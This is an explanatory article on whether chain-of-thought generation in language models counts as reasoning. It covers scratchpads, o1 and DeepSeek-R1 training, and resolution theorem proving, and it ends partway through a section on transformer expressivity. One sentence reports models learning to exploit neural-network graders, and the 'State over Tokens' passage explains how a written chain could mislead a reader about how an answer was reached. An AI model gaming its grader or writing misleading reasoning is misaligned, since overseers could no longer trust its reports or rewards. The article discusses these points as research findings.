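# Whether Chain-of-Thought Generation in Language Models Is Reasoning: A Comparison with Symbolic Deduction and Probabilistic Inference

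## What is the dispute about?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models generate a long run of tokens, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. It often reads like a person's notes while working through a problem, and models usually get more problems right when they write one. Researchers disagree about whether writing a chain of thought amounts to reasoning. Some use "reasoning" as the name for those tokens. Others reserve the word for steps that lead logically to the answer, or for provably reliable procedures, such as algorithms for deduction.

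### How a language model writes

A language model takes a text as input and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program can generate text by sampling a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Each run, or forward pass, yields one new token. The loop stops when the program samples a special token that marks the end.

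If x is the question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The formula is the same for a proof, a recipe or a string of nonsense. Once the model picks a token, it cannot delete it, and the token becomes part of the input to every later pass. If a step is wrong, the model can only correct it later in the text.

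The rule for picking tokens can decide whether a chain of thought appears at all. *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2025), the slides for a Stanford lecture, uses this problem as an example: I have 3 apples and my dad has 2 more than me; how many do we have in total? If the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), a model that has had only general training on text is likely to answer "5 apples", which is wrong. If the program instead starts the response with "I", a less probable first token, the model works out that dad has 5 apples and that 3 + 5 = 8. Starting with "We" gives the right total with no steps. Zhou concludes that the worked solutions are already among the model's possible outputs, and that prompting and further training make them more probable.

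### An example in invented words

Suppose that every vek is a lom, that every lom is a tarp, and that Pim is a vek. Is Pim a tarp?

The answer is that Pim is a tarp. Veks and tarps do not exist, so a model cannot have recalled this from a sentence about them in its training data, as it could if asked whether Socrates is mortal. But the training data almost certainly contains arguments of the same form with other words, so the model could still be imitating the pattern.

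When asked whether Pim is a tarp, a model may answer only "Yes", or it may first write a chain of thought: "Pim is a vek. Every vek is a lom, so Pim is a lom. Every lom is a tarp, so Pim is a tarp." Both inferences are valid, meaning that each conclusion must be true if its premises are. The chain also changes the input to the forward pass that produces the answer. That input now includes "Pim is a tarp", which "Yes" only restates. Without the chain, the network has to get from the question to the answer in one pass.

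### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Zhou traces the use of written intermediate steps to a 2017 DeepMind paper on algebra word problems. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) applied the technique to large transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one before it produces a token. To get around this limit, Nye and colleagues had the model write a "scratchpad", an arbitrary sequence of tokens, before the answer. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they wrote out the schoolbook method as text: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; the sum is 86.

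Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain model size, those with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at the largest size tested. On sums with nine and ten digits, the scratchpad models improved steadily with size and the others failed completely. A scratchpad did not always help. When models were trained on only 374 problems to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%. In all these experiments, people supplied the algorithm and the model learned to reproduce its steps.

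Weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar behavior without any extra training. They put a few solved problems, with the working written out, before the new question. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent working that made no sense, and were less accurate than when they gave only an answer.

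Wei and colleagues also read the chains behind 50 correct answers to GSM8K questions and found that 48 had correct working and two reached the answer by luck. The sample is small, and the answers are numbers, which a model will seldom guess correctly. Lucky answers are much more likely on a yes-or-no question like the one about Pim. The paper's title contains the word "reasoning", but in the closing discussion Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" and add that nothing guarantees a correct path to the answer.

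Developers moved from prompting models to training them. They first trained models to imitate solutions written by people, but according to Zhou, this approach did not generalize well. They then let a model write its own solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that responses that earned a high reward become more probable.

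OpenAI kept the details to itself, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose training worked as follows. A template asked for a reasoning process between one pair of markers and an answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave each response a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and a further reward for using the markers. It then compared each response with the other 15:

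Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses use the markers and four have the right answer. Those four get an advantage Aᵢ of about 1.7 and the other twelve get about −0.6, so the update makes the four more probable and the twelve less probable. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

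This reward does not depend on the steps. Suppose the model writes that Pim is a lom, that every tarp is a lom and that Pim is therefore a tarp. The second statement gets the rule backwards, and the conclusion does not follow, just as a cat is not a dog because cats and dogs are both animals. But the final answer, "Yes", is still correct, so the response receives the same reward as a flawless derivation. DeepSeek's researchers chose this design because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find, and because they had seen models learn to exploit neural networks used as graders. For the released model, R1, they added training on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. The language reward made the text easier to read and slightly reduced accuracy, but it did not assess whether one sentence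 follows from another.

### Two definitions

Zhou, who founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, opened the April 2025 Stanford lecture *Large Language Model Reasoning* with the question of whether language models can reason. Zhou replied "I don't know", since the answer depends on the definition, and reported never having joined the debates about it. For the lecture, Zhou defined reasoning as the intermediate tokens between input and output. One slide shows two correct responses to a request for the last letters of the words "artificial intelligence". It labels the bare answer "le" as "No reasoning" and the response that names the last letter of each word before joining them as "Reasoning".

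This definition is a stipulation. It is useful to an engineer because anyone can see whether the tokens are there, count them, and measure how accuracy changes without them. It also commits Zhou to very little. Zhou repeatedly reminds the lecture audience that language models are probabilistic models and not humans, and declines to talk about giving a model incentives to think. But on one slide Zhou goes further and claims that a "human-like reasoning process emerges from token-to-token generation". That is a claim about what the process is like, and no definition can establish it.

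Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) set aside the question of whether models reason as humans do, which they consider hard to pin down, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their test for reasoning is whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens together lead to the solution "in some logical way". Making the right answer more probable is not enough, since any text in front of an answer changes the probabilities. They hold that chains of thought fail this test, citing experiments in which models did well after training on wrong or irrelevant traces.

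The paper's position is narrower than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve performance and that a passage may sometimes make sense as reasoning, but they deny that a reader can rely on this. They exempt from their criticism research on how the tokens help the model, and the commands that a model sends to other programs, because these work only if the programs can interpret them.

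Four possible responses to the question about Pim show where the two definitions part.

| Response | Intermediate tokens? | Valid steps? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | No | None written | Yes |
| "Pim is a vek, so Pim is a lom. Every lom is a tarp, so Pim is a tarp. Yes." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Pim is a vek, so Pim is a lom. Every tarp is a lom, so Pim is a tarp. Yes." | Yes | No | Yes |
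| "Pim is a vek, so Pim is a lom. Every lom is a tarp, so Pim is a tarp. No." | Yes | Yes, until the answer | No |

Zhou's definition covers every response except the bare "Yes". Of the three responses with a chain of thought, only the one with valid steps and the right answer meets the definition used by Kambhampati and colleagues. Someone can accept both definitions without contradiction and say that a model "reasons" in Zhou's sense but often fails to in Kambhampati's.

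The factual disagreement is about how to interpret the tokens. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and in one solution the model broke off, called this an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. Kambhampati and colleagues object that each forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token in its input, so the word is not evidence of a sudden change of state. They are right that the text so far determines everything one pass can take over from another, but the text alone does not show what the network computed in the pass that produced the word.

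### Text, computation and reliability

By 2026, hardly anyone in this dispute denied that the models work. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May. Kambhampati commented, "We are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought. But OpenAI had published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

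Much of this dispute confuses three things that people call reasoning. The first is the written text, which a reader or a program can check for valid steps. The second is the computation in the network, the hidden activations that turn the question into an answer, which researchers can study only by measuring or altering the network itself. The third is reliability, which is how often the system answers correctly across a class of questions.

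Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, draws a similar distinction, but with a different third item. Wang separates the content of the text, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of step-by-step computation that extra tokens allow, and asks which best explains why models perform better with a chain of thought. Most experiments change all three at once, because a longer chain has more content, takes the network through different hidden states, and adds forward passes. Wang judges that the evidence favors the hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens, with the text as a partial interface to them. This is a default hypothesis with known exceptions, such as systems in which a separate program computes the answer from the written steps. Wang does not list reliability as a candidate because it is what the candidates are meant to explain.

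A conclusion about the text, the computation or the reliability may not hold for the other two. A network might compute "Yes" in its first forward pass, merely because "tarp" is the last category in the rules, and then write a valid derivation that had no effect on that answer. This shortcut would show up if the model were told that Pim is a tarp and asked whether Pim is a vek, because "Yes" no longer follows. Conversely, a network could apply both rules internally and print only the answer. A model might also apply the rules and write a valid chain for Pim, yet make mistakes when there are thirty rules instead of two, so one good derivation is weak evidence that the model will get longer ones right.

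The experiments with wrong traces may show that the text need not be an argument, but they do not show that the network is only retrieving patterns. Solving a famous problem shows that a model can reach a hard result, but not how often it would fail on similar problems. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that one wants an AI system to be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls that reasoning.

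## What does a deduction algorithm guarantee?

Mathematicians can prove what a deduction program will and will not do. Such a proof covers every input, including those nobody has tried, whereas testing a language model shows only how it handles the questions in the test. This is why people who reserve the word "reasoning" for reliable procedures often have deduction in mind.

### Formulas and rules

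A deduction program needs its input in a formal language, which has a fixed set of symbols and a grammar precise enough for a program to check whether a string of symbols is a formula. A common choice is first-order logic, which can express statements about one thing ("Pim is a vek") and about all or some things ("every vek is a lom").

An interpretation gives a formula its meaning by assigning an object to each name and a set of objects to each category. For example, Pim could be a dog and the veks the poodles, or Pim could be the number 7 and the veks the primes. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true, and a step is valid if its premises entail its conclusion.

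An inference rule is a pattern for writing new formulas: given formulas of certain shapes, one may add a formula of another shape. A program can follow such a rule without any interpretation, so someone has to show that the rule agrees with entailment. Write Γ for the premises, α for the conclusion, Γ ⊢ α for "the rules can derive α from Γ" and Γ ⊨ α for "Γ entails α". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives these definitions:

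- Soundness: if Γ ⊢ α, then Γ ⊨ α.
- Completeness: if Γ ⊨ α, then Γ ⊢ α.

A sound system derives only what the premises entail, and a complete system can derive everything they entail. The encyclopedia ranks soundness higher, since an unsound system can derive falsehoods from true premises, whereas an incomplete one leaves some truths unproved.

### A proof that Pim is a tarp

*A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) introduced a system for computers with a single inference rule, called resolution. The rule works on clauses, which are simple statements joined by "or", any of which may be negated. For example, "Every vek is a lom" becomes "x is not a vek, or x is a lom", where x can be anything.

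In its simplest form, the rule lets a program go from "A or L" and "B or not L" to "A or B". This is valid because L is either true or false. If L is true, the second clause can hold only if B is true. If L is false, the first clause can hold only if A is true. Either way, "A or B" is true.

To prove a conclusion, the program adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction.

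| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is not a vek, or x is a lom | Premise |
| 2 | x is not a lom, or x is a tarp | Premise |
| 3 | Pim is a vek | Premise |
| 4 | Pim is not a tarp | Negation of the conclusion |
| 5 | Pim is not a lom | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Pim is not a vek | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | (empty clause) | Lines 3 and 6 |

Line 2 holds for any x, so it holds for Pim, which means that Pim is not a lom or Pim is a tarp. Line 4 rules out that Pim is a tarp, which leaves line 5, that Pim is not a lom. The program substitutes Pim for x without guessing, using an algorithm called unification that computes the most general substitution that makes two expressions match. Similarly, line 1 implies that Pim is not a vek or Pim is a lom. Line 5 rules out that Pim is a lom, which leaves line 6, that Pim is not a vek.

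Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, and canceling them leaves an empty clause. An "or" statement is true only if at least one of its parts is true, so the empty clause, which has no parts, is false in every interpretation. Lines 1 to 4 entail the empty clause, so no interpretation makes all four of them true. Therefore, whenever the three premises are true, "Pim is not a tarp" is false.

The program could have reached the contradiction in other ways. For example, lines 1 and 2 together imply "x is not a vek, or x is a tarp", which also leads to the contradiction. The premises guarantee that each line is true, but they do not determine which line the program writes next.

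Now suppose that Pim is a tarp and the question is whether Pim is a vek. The program starts with lines 1 and 2, along with "Pim is a tarp" and "Pim is not a vek". It can again combine lines 1 and 2, but then it finds no new pair to cancel and stops without a contradiction. Robinson proved that if a finite set of clauses is contradictory, repeated resolution will produce the empty clause after a finite number of rounds. The program stopped without producing it, so it has shown that "Pim is a vek" does not follow.

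### What the guarantee covers

Robinson's theorem applies to every finite set of clauses. If each line of a derivation is true whenever the lines it is derived from are true, the last line is true whenever the premises are, however long the derivation is. Research problems can require hundreds of thousands of steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With thirty rules about veks and loms instead of two, the search may take longer, but each step is just as certain.

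The meaning of the words makes no difference either. Soundness covers all interpretations, so replacing "vek" with "poodle" or "prime number" throughout leaves the derivation valid. The program derives a conclusion that sounds absurd in the same way as any other.

The steps need not look convincing to a reader. Logicians had traditionally kept each step small enough for a person to see at once that it was correct. Robinson required only that a rule be sound and that an algorithm be able to decide whether the rule has been applied correctly. One of his examples is the theorem that if an operation is associative, and the equations x · a = b and a · y = b always have solutions, then there is an element e such that c · e = c for every element c. Resolution proves this in three steps, each too complex, in Robinson's view, for a person to grasp all at once.

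These theorems are about the rules themselves, and a program with a bug may not follow those rules. Programmers also change the rules for speed. Two faster versions of resolution restrict which pairs of clauses the program may combine. In one, at least one clause in the pair must be a single statement. In the other, at least one must come from the original set. Both versions are sound, but each misses some proofs.

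### Premises and translation

The proof guarantees that its conclusion is true only if the premises are true. If some loms are not tarps, the proof about Pim is still valid, but Pim may not be a tarp. If the premises contradict each other, the program can "prove" both that Pim is a tarp and that Pim is not, because the premises already contain the contradiction it searches for. Ordinary logic also has no way to express that a premise is merely likely. Probabilistic inference handles such premises.

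Someone also has to translate the problem into formulas, and the guarantee does not cover the translation. "All veks are not loms" can mean that no vek is a lom or that some veks are not. The two readings give different formulas with different consequences, and a solver will reason correctly from whichever one it receives. The same problem arises with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people encoding a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a theorem they didn't intend.

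### When the search does not end

In the reversed question about Pim, the program ran out of clauses to combine, but this does not always happen. Robinson gives an example with two clauses amounting to "0 is a number" and "x is not a number, or the successor of x is a number". Resolution derives that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and never stops. Robinson added a test that detects this case and deletes the clause responsible.

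No collection of such tests can catch every case. Church's *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) and Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Turing first showed that no general method can tell whether a given computing machine will ever print the symbol 0. He then constructed, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints 0. An algorithm that decided provability could therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, which is impossible.

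Turing also noted that a machine can list all the provable formulas. If a proof exists, a complete search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may run forever, and a person watching cannot tell whether it will eventually succeed. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. Cook (1971) points out in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that no computable function of a formula's length gives a time limit within which the search is sure to find a proof if one exists.

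Problems like the one about Pim avoid this difficulty because they contain a finite number of names and no functions such as "the successor of". A program can replace each general rule with its instances for those names. There are then finitely many possible clauses, so the search must end.

### How long the search takes

A search that is guaranteed to finish can still take too long. Propositional logic combines whole statements using "and", "or" and "not", and has no "all" or "some". A program can decide whether premises entail a conclusion by trying every combination of true and false for the statements. With 30 statements there are about a billion combinations, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

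Satisfiability is the problem of finding a combination of truth values that makes a formula true. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cook proved that such a method would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Computer scientists describe satisfiability as NP-complete. Cook took the theorem as evidence that the problem is hard, but did not prove that it is.

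Many researchers used to assume a stronger claim, the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that even when each clause has only three parts, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of statements, n. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describe the new algorithm, which works for clauses of any fixed length. Its running time is roughly 2 to a power that grows slightly more slowly than n, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers people use in practice.

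Whether a polynomial-time method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026 (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that no such method exists at 96%. A proof that none exists would apply to the worst case, and many individual problems would remain easy.

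### Finding a proof and checking one

The order in which a program combines clauses can greatly affect how many steps it takes to find a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the argument that if everything is a P or a Q, every P is an R, and every Q is an R, then something is an R. A program that combines every possible pair in each round reaches the contradiction at line 21, after deriving one clause six times. A program that always uses its most recent clause can reach it at line 8.

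Checking a finished proof involves no such choices. To check line 5 of the proof about Pim, a program reads lines 2 and 4, confirms that one contains a statement the other negates, cancels the pair and compares the remainder with line 5. It checks lines 6 and 7 the same way. The work grows with the length of the finished proof, however many false starts the search made.

Such a checker would reject the flawed chain "Pim is a lom. Every tarp is a lom, so Pim is a tarp." The premises become the clauses "Pim is a lom" and "x is not a tarp, or x is a lom". Neither clause contains the negation of anything in the other, so resolution cannot combine them. The conclusion happens to be true given the original rules, which was enough to earn the full reward in DeepSeek's training, but the checker tests whether each step follows from its premises.

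Proof checkers such as Lean use richer rules than resolution, but they also separate finding proofs from checking them. Most of their code helps people find and write proofs. The kernel, a small part of the code, is the only part that can accept a proof, and every step must follow its fixed rules. If a bug elsewhere produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore have to trust the kernel and the machine it runs on, and the kernel's small size makes it easier to inspect. The kernel applies the same test whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

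The difference in difficulty between finding a proof and checking one is closely connected to the P versus NP problem. Fortnow explains that if P equals NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof.

### Deduction as a model of reasoning

Deduction appealed to early researchers in artificial intelligence because one procedure could serve every subject. In *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, Green (1969) showed how a program could answer questions by expressing facts in first-order logic and drawing inferences by resolution. People can teach such a program a new subject by adding premises, without changing the procedure, and each answer comes with a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "automated reasoning" has come to mean mainly valid deduction of the kind found in mathematics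 and logic.

Mathematical proofs can start from only a few premises. In the 1990s, a theorem prover called EQP helped settle whether all Robbins algebras, a type of abstract structure, are Boolean algebras. Several well-known logicians had tried to answer this question and failed. Three equations define a Robbins algebra. The people running the program also supplied a known result that it was enough to prove that some x and y satisfy x + y = x.

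Everyday questions require far more facts and rules. To answer the earlier question about the cafeteria that uses some of its apples and buys more, a program that only deduces must also be given the rules that using an apple removes it from the stock, that buying one adds it, and that the other apples stay where they are. The question omits these because any reader knows them. People had to write down such facts and rules one by one, for every subject, and keep them consistent. Researchers came to call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and it was a major argument against deduction as a general model of reasoning. Language models learn much of this knowledge from text without anyone listing it, but no theorem guarantees the conclusions they draw from it.

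In some systems, a language model now translates the question into logic and a solver does the deduction. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary chains of thought, using models from 2025. On standard tests, which mostly need no more than five steps, the solver typically improved the strongest models by less than one percentage point. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, the systems with a solver retained 76.7% of their accuracy, while chains of thought retained 62.2%.

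A sound solver is as reliable at the seventeenth step as at the first, so these systems probably lost accuracy when translating the English into formulas. When a model wrote a malformed formula, the system picked an answer at random. Wang and colleagues found that malformed formulas were the main problem for small models. Mid-sized models usually wrote well-formed formulas, and most of their remaining errors came from formulas that did not mean the same as the English.

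## What can a model compute with intermediate tokens that it cannot compute without them?

A resolution program can take as many steps as a proof requires. A language model that answers immediately has a single forward pass, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Writing intermediate tokens first lets it take more, and researchers have proved theorems about how much a given number of tokens adds to what it can compute.

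### The depth of a forward pass

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines each token's list with information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

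A computer can process all positions in a layer at once, because no position's result depends on another's from the same layer. The layers have to run one after another, because each uses the output of the one before. A network with 60 layers therefore goes through 60 rounds of computation, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. A longer question increases the amount of computation done in parallel, but not the number of steps that can build on earlier results.

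Results also move only from lower layers to higher ones. If a result first appears in layer 50, layer 10 cannot use it at that position or any later one unless the model writes it as a token, which enters the bottom layer in the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. Zhou, who defined reasoning as intermediate tokens, co-wrote the paper.

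### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 2. Someone swaps the cups two at a time. Where does the ball end up?

| Swap | Places swapped | Ball's place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 3 |

A model that writes the ball's place after each swap produces the chain of thought "5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 3". To compute each place, the network needs only the last place it wrote and the next swap. If the swap involves that place, the ball moves to the other place in the pair; otherwise it stays where it is. A few layers are enough for this, and the thousandth swap takes no more layers than the first.

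Without the chain, the network has to get from the list of swaps to "3" in one pass. If it tracked the ball one swap per layer, it would run out of layers on a long list. A faster method is to combine neighboring swaps. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement of the five cups, as do swaps 3 and 4, and swaps 5 and 6. The network can work out all these combinations in one round, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds, so a network with dozens of layers could in principle handle a very long list. But the number of layers is fixed, and the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

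The difficulty also depends on the number of cups. With two cups, the ball's place depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a network can count the swaps in parallel, ignoring their order. Known methods for three and four cups also take a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Complexity theorists generally assume that no such method exists for five.

### What the theorems say about chains of different lengths

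The theorems compare transformers with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute simple functions of their inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits may also use gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

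According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Working out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects lies outside TC⁰, under the standard assumption about five cups. If that assumption holds, no transformer that answers immediately can find the ball for lists of every length. (A network that could always find one ball could do so for all five starting places side by side, which would give the complete rearrangement.)

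The networks in these results can use slightly more precise numbers as the input gets longer. Li and colleagues proved a stricter limit for networks whose numbers have fixed precision. Without a chain of thought, such a network cannot even solve the two-cup problem for lists of every length.

Their main theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve, if it writes about T tokens. T may grow as any polynomial in the input length n. The numbers in the network can have fixed precision, but the number of values at each position must grow in proportion to log n so that the network can tell the positions apart.

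In the proof, the model writes one token for each gate. For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two gates, x₃ = NOT x₁ and x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for x₃ and then 1 for x₄, which is the answer. The numbers that mark each position also encode the next gate's type and where to find its inputs. Attention retrieves those inputs, and the layer's small network computes the gate's output.

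In this construction, the circuit's wiring is part of the network's weights, and the theorem allows different weights for each input length. It therefore covers some problems that no algorithm can solve, such as whether the nth machine in a list of all computing machines ever halts. For each n the answer is a single bit, which the weights for inputs of length n could contain.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied transformers in which one network must handle inputs of every length. They proved that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with about t intermediate tokens. Conversely, if a transformer solves a problem with t intermediate tokens, a Turing machine can solve it in about t² + n² steps, where n is the input length, ignoring logarithmic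 factors. The gain from intermediate tokens therefore depends on how their number grows with the input length.

| Number of tokens | What the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n | Merrill and Sabharwal found no problem where this many tokens help |
| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once | Finding the ball under five cups |
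| Proportional to n² | Among others, some problems about networks of connections | Whether one can drive from A to B through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Whether a set of facts and "if A and B, then C" rules is consistent |

The theorem about what transformers can do assumes an idealized network. Each attention head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, whereas real models usually give every position at least a little weight. A position cannot attend to itself, and the network can rescale a chosen part of its activations separately. As in the results on transformers without a chain, precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The upper limits in the table do not depend on the idealized attention or the rescaling.

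Li and colleagues also found that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little computational power. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens at each of ten steps can write only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, which takes more gates but hardly any more depth.

The last row of the table is relevant to deduction. Once a program fills in the names, "Every vek is a lom" becomes a rule of the form "if A, then C". A transformer can answer every question about such rules with a chain of polynomial length, but it cannot answer them all in a single pass, assuming that some polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰. A chain of polynomial length can solve every instance of satisfiability only if P equals NP, so intermediate tokens do not remove the difficulty that deduction programs face. If the length of the chain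 has no limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. It could then run a complete search for a proof in first-order logic, though, like other such searches, it might never end.

A transformer with suitable weights could therefore carry out Robinson's resolution procedure in its chain of thought, and the result would be as certain as an ordinary program's.

### Whether training finds the weights

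The proofs construct the weights by hand, so they show that such weights exist, but not that training would find them or that any existing model has them.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on problems including rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the transformers' accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number between 1 and 5. When trained to write the combined rearrangement after each step, even transformers with few layers learned the task.

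Training on written steps also gives a network more information about the right answers, which alone might explain the improvement. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding those results back in as input. These networks still failed on rearrangements of five objects. They did much better at adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, where the order of the numbers does not matter and parallel computation is enough. The networks with a chain of thought evidently gained from using their earlier results.

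This shows that training can find good weights when people supply every intermediate result. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each input length, so the experiment does not show whether a network trained on short lists would handle longer ones. It also does not show what a model learns when it is rewarded only for its final answers.

### Tokens as the state of a computation

In the cup example, the written numbers mean what they appear to mean. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that this need not be so. They compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory returns to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but might do several calculations mentally before writing down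 a result, and might use private abbreviations, so an outsider could easily misread the board.

A language model is in the same position, because the text so far is all that each pass inherits from earlier passes. Programs do store hidden activations from earlier passes to save time, but the network could recompute them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues therefore call the tokens the state of the computation, meaning the information a process must keep to continue.

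They illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It begins with C₀ = 1, and each later number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A function that computes each number from the ones before it can write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs all five earlier numbers to compute the last one, which is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. But those numbers don't explain how it got 42, because they don't show the multiplications and additions. The list may also leave out results. A function that computed two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would write 1, 5, 42.

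The written numbers could even be wrong. Suppose the function adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 before using it. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. None of these is the right Catalan number, but the function subtracts 10 from the last one and gives the correct answer, 42.

These examples show that useful intermediate tokens can be incomplete or misleading to a reader. They are not evidence that language models use such codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that models might not, because they first learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, which may make them more likely to write intermediate states in words that keep roughly their ordinary meaning. Only experiments can show whether the chains of actual models describe how they reach their answers.

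If the intermediate tokens are a state, a model's answer can depend on them even when they do not form an argument for it. This would be reasoning under Zhou's definition but not under Kambhampati's.

### Replacing the chain with dots

The tokens could also help without carrying any information, because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots.

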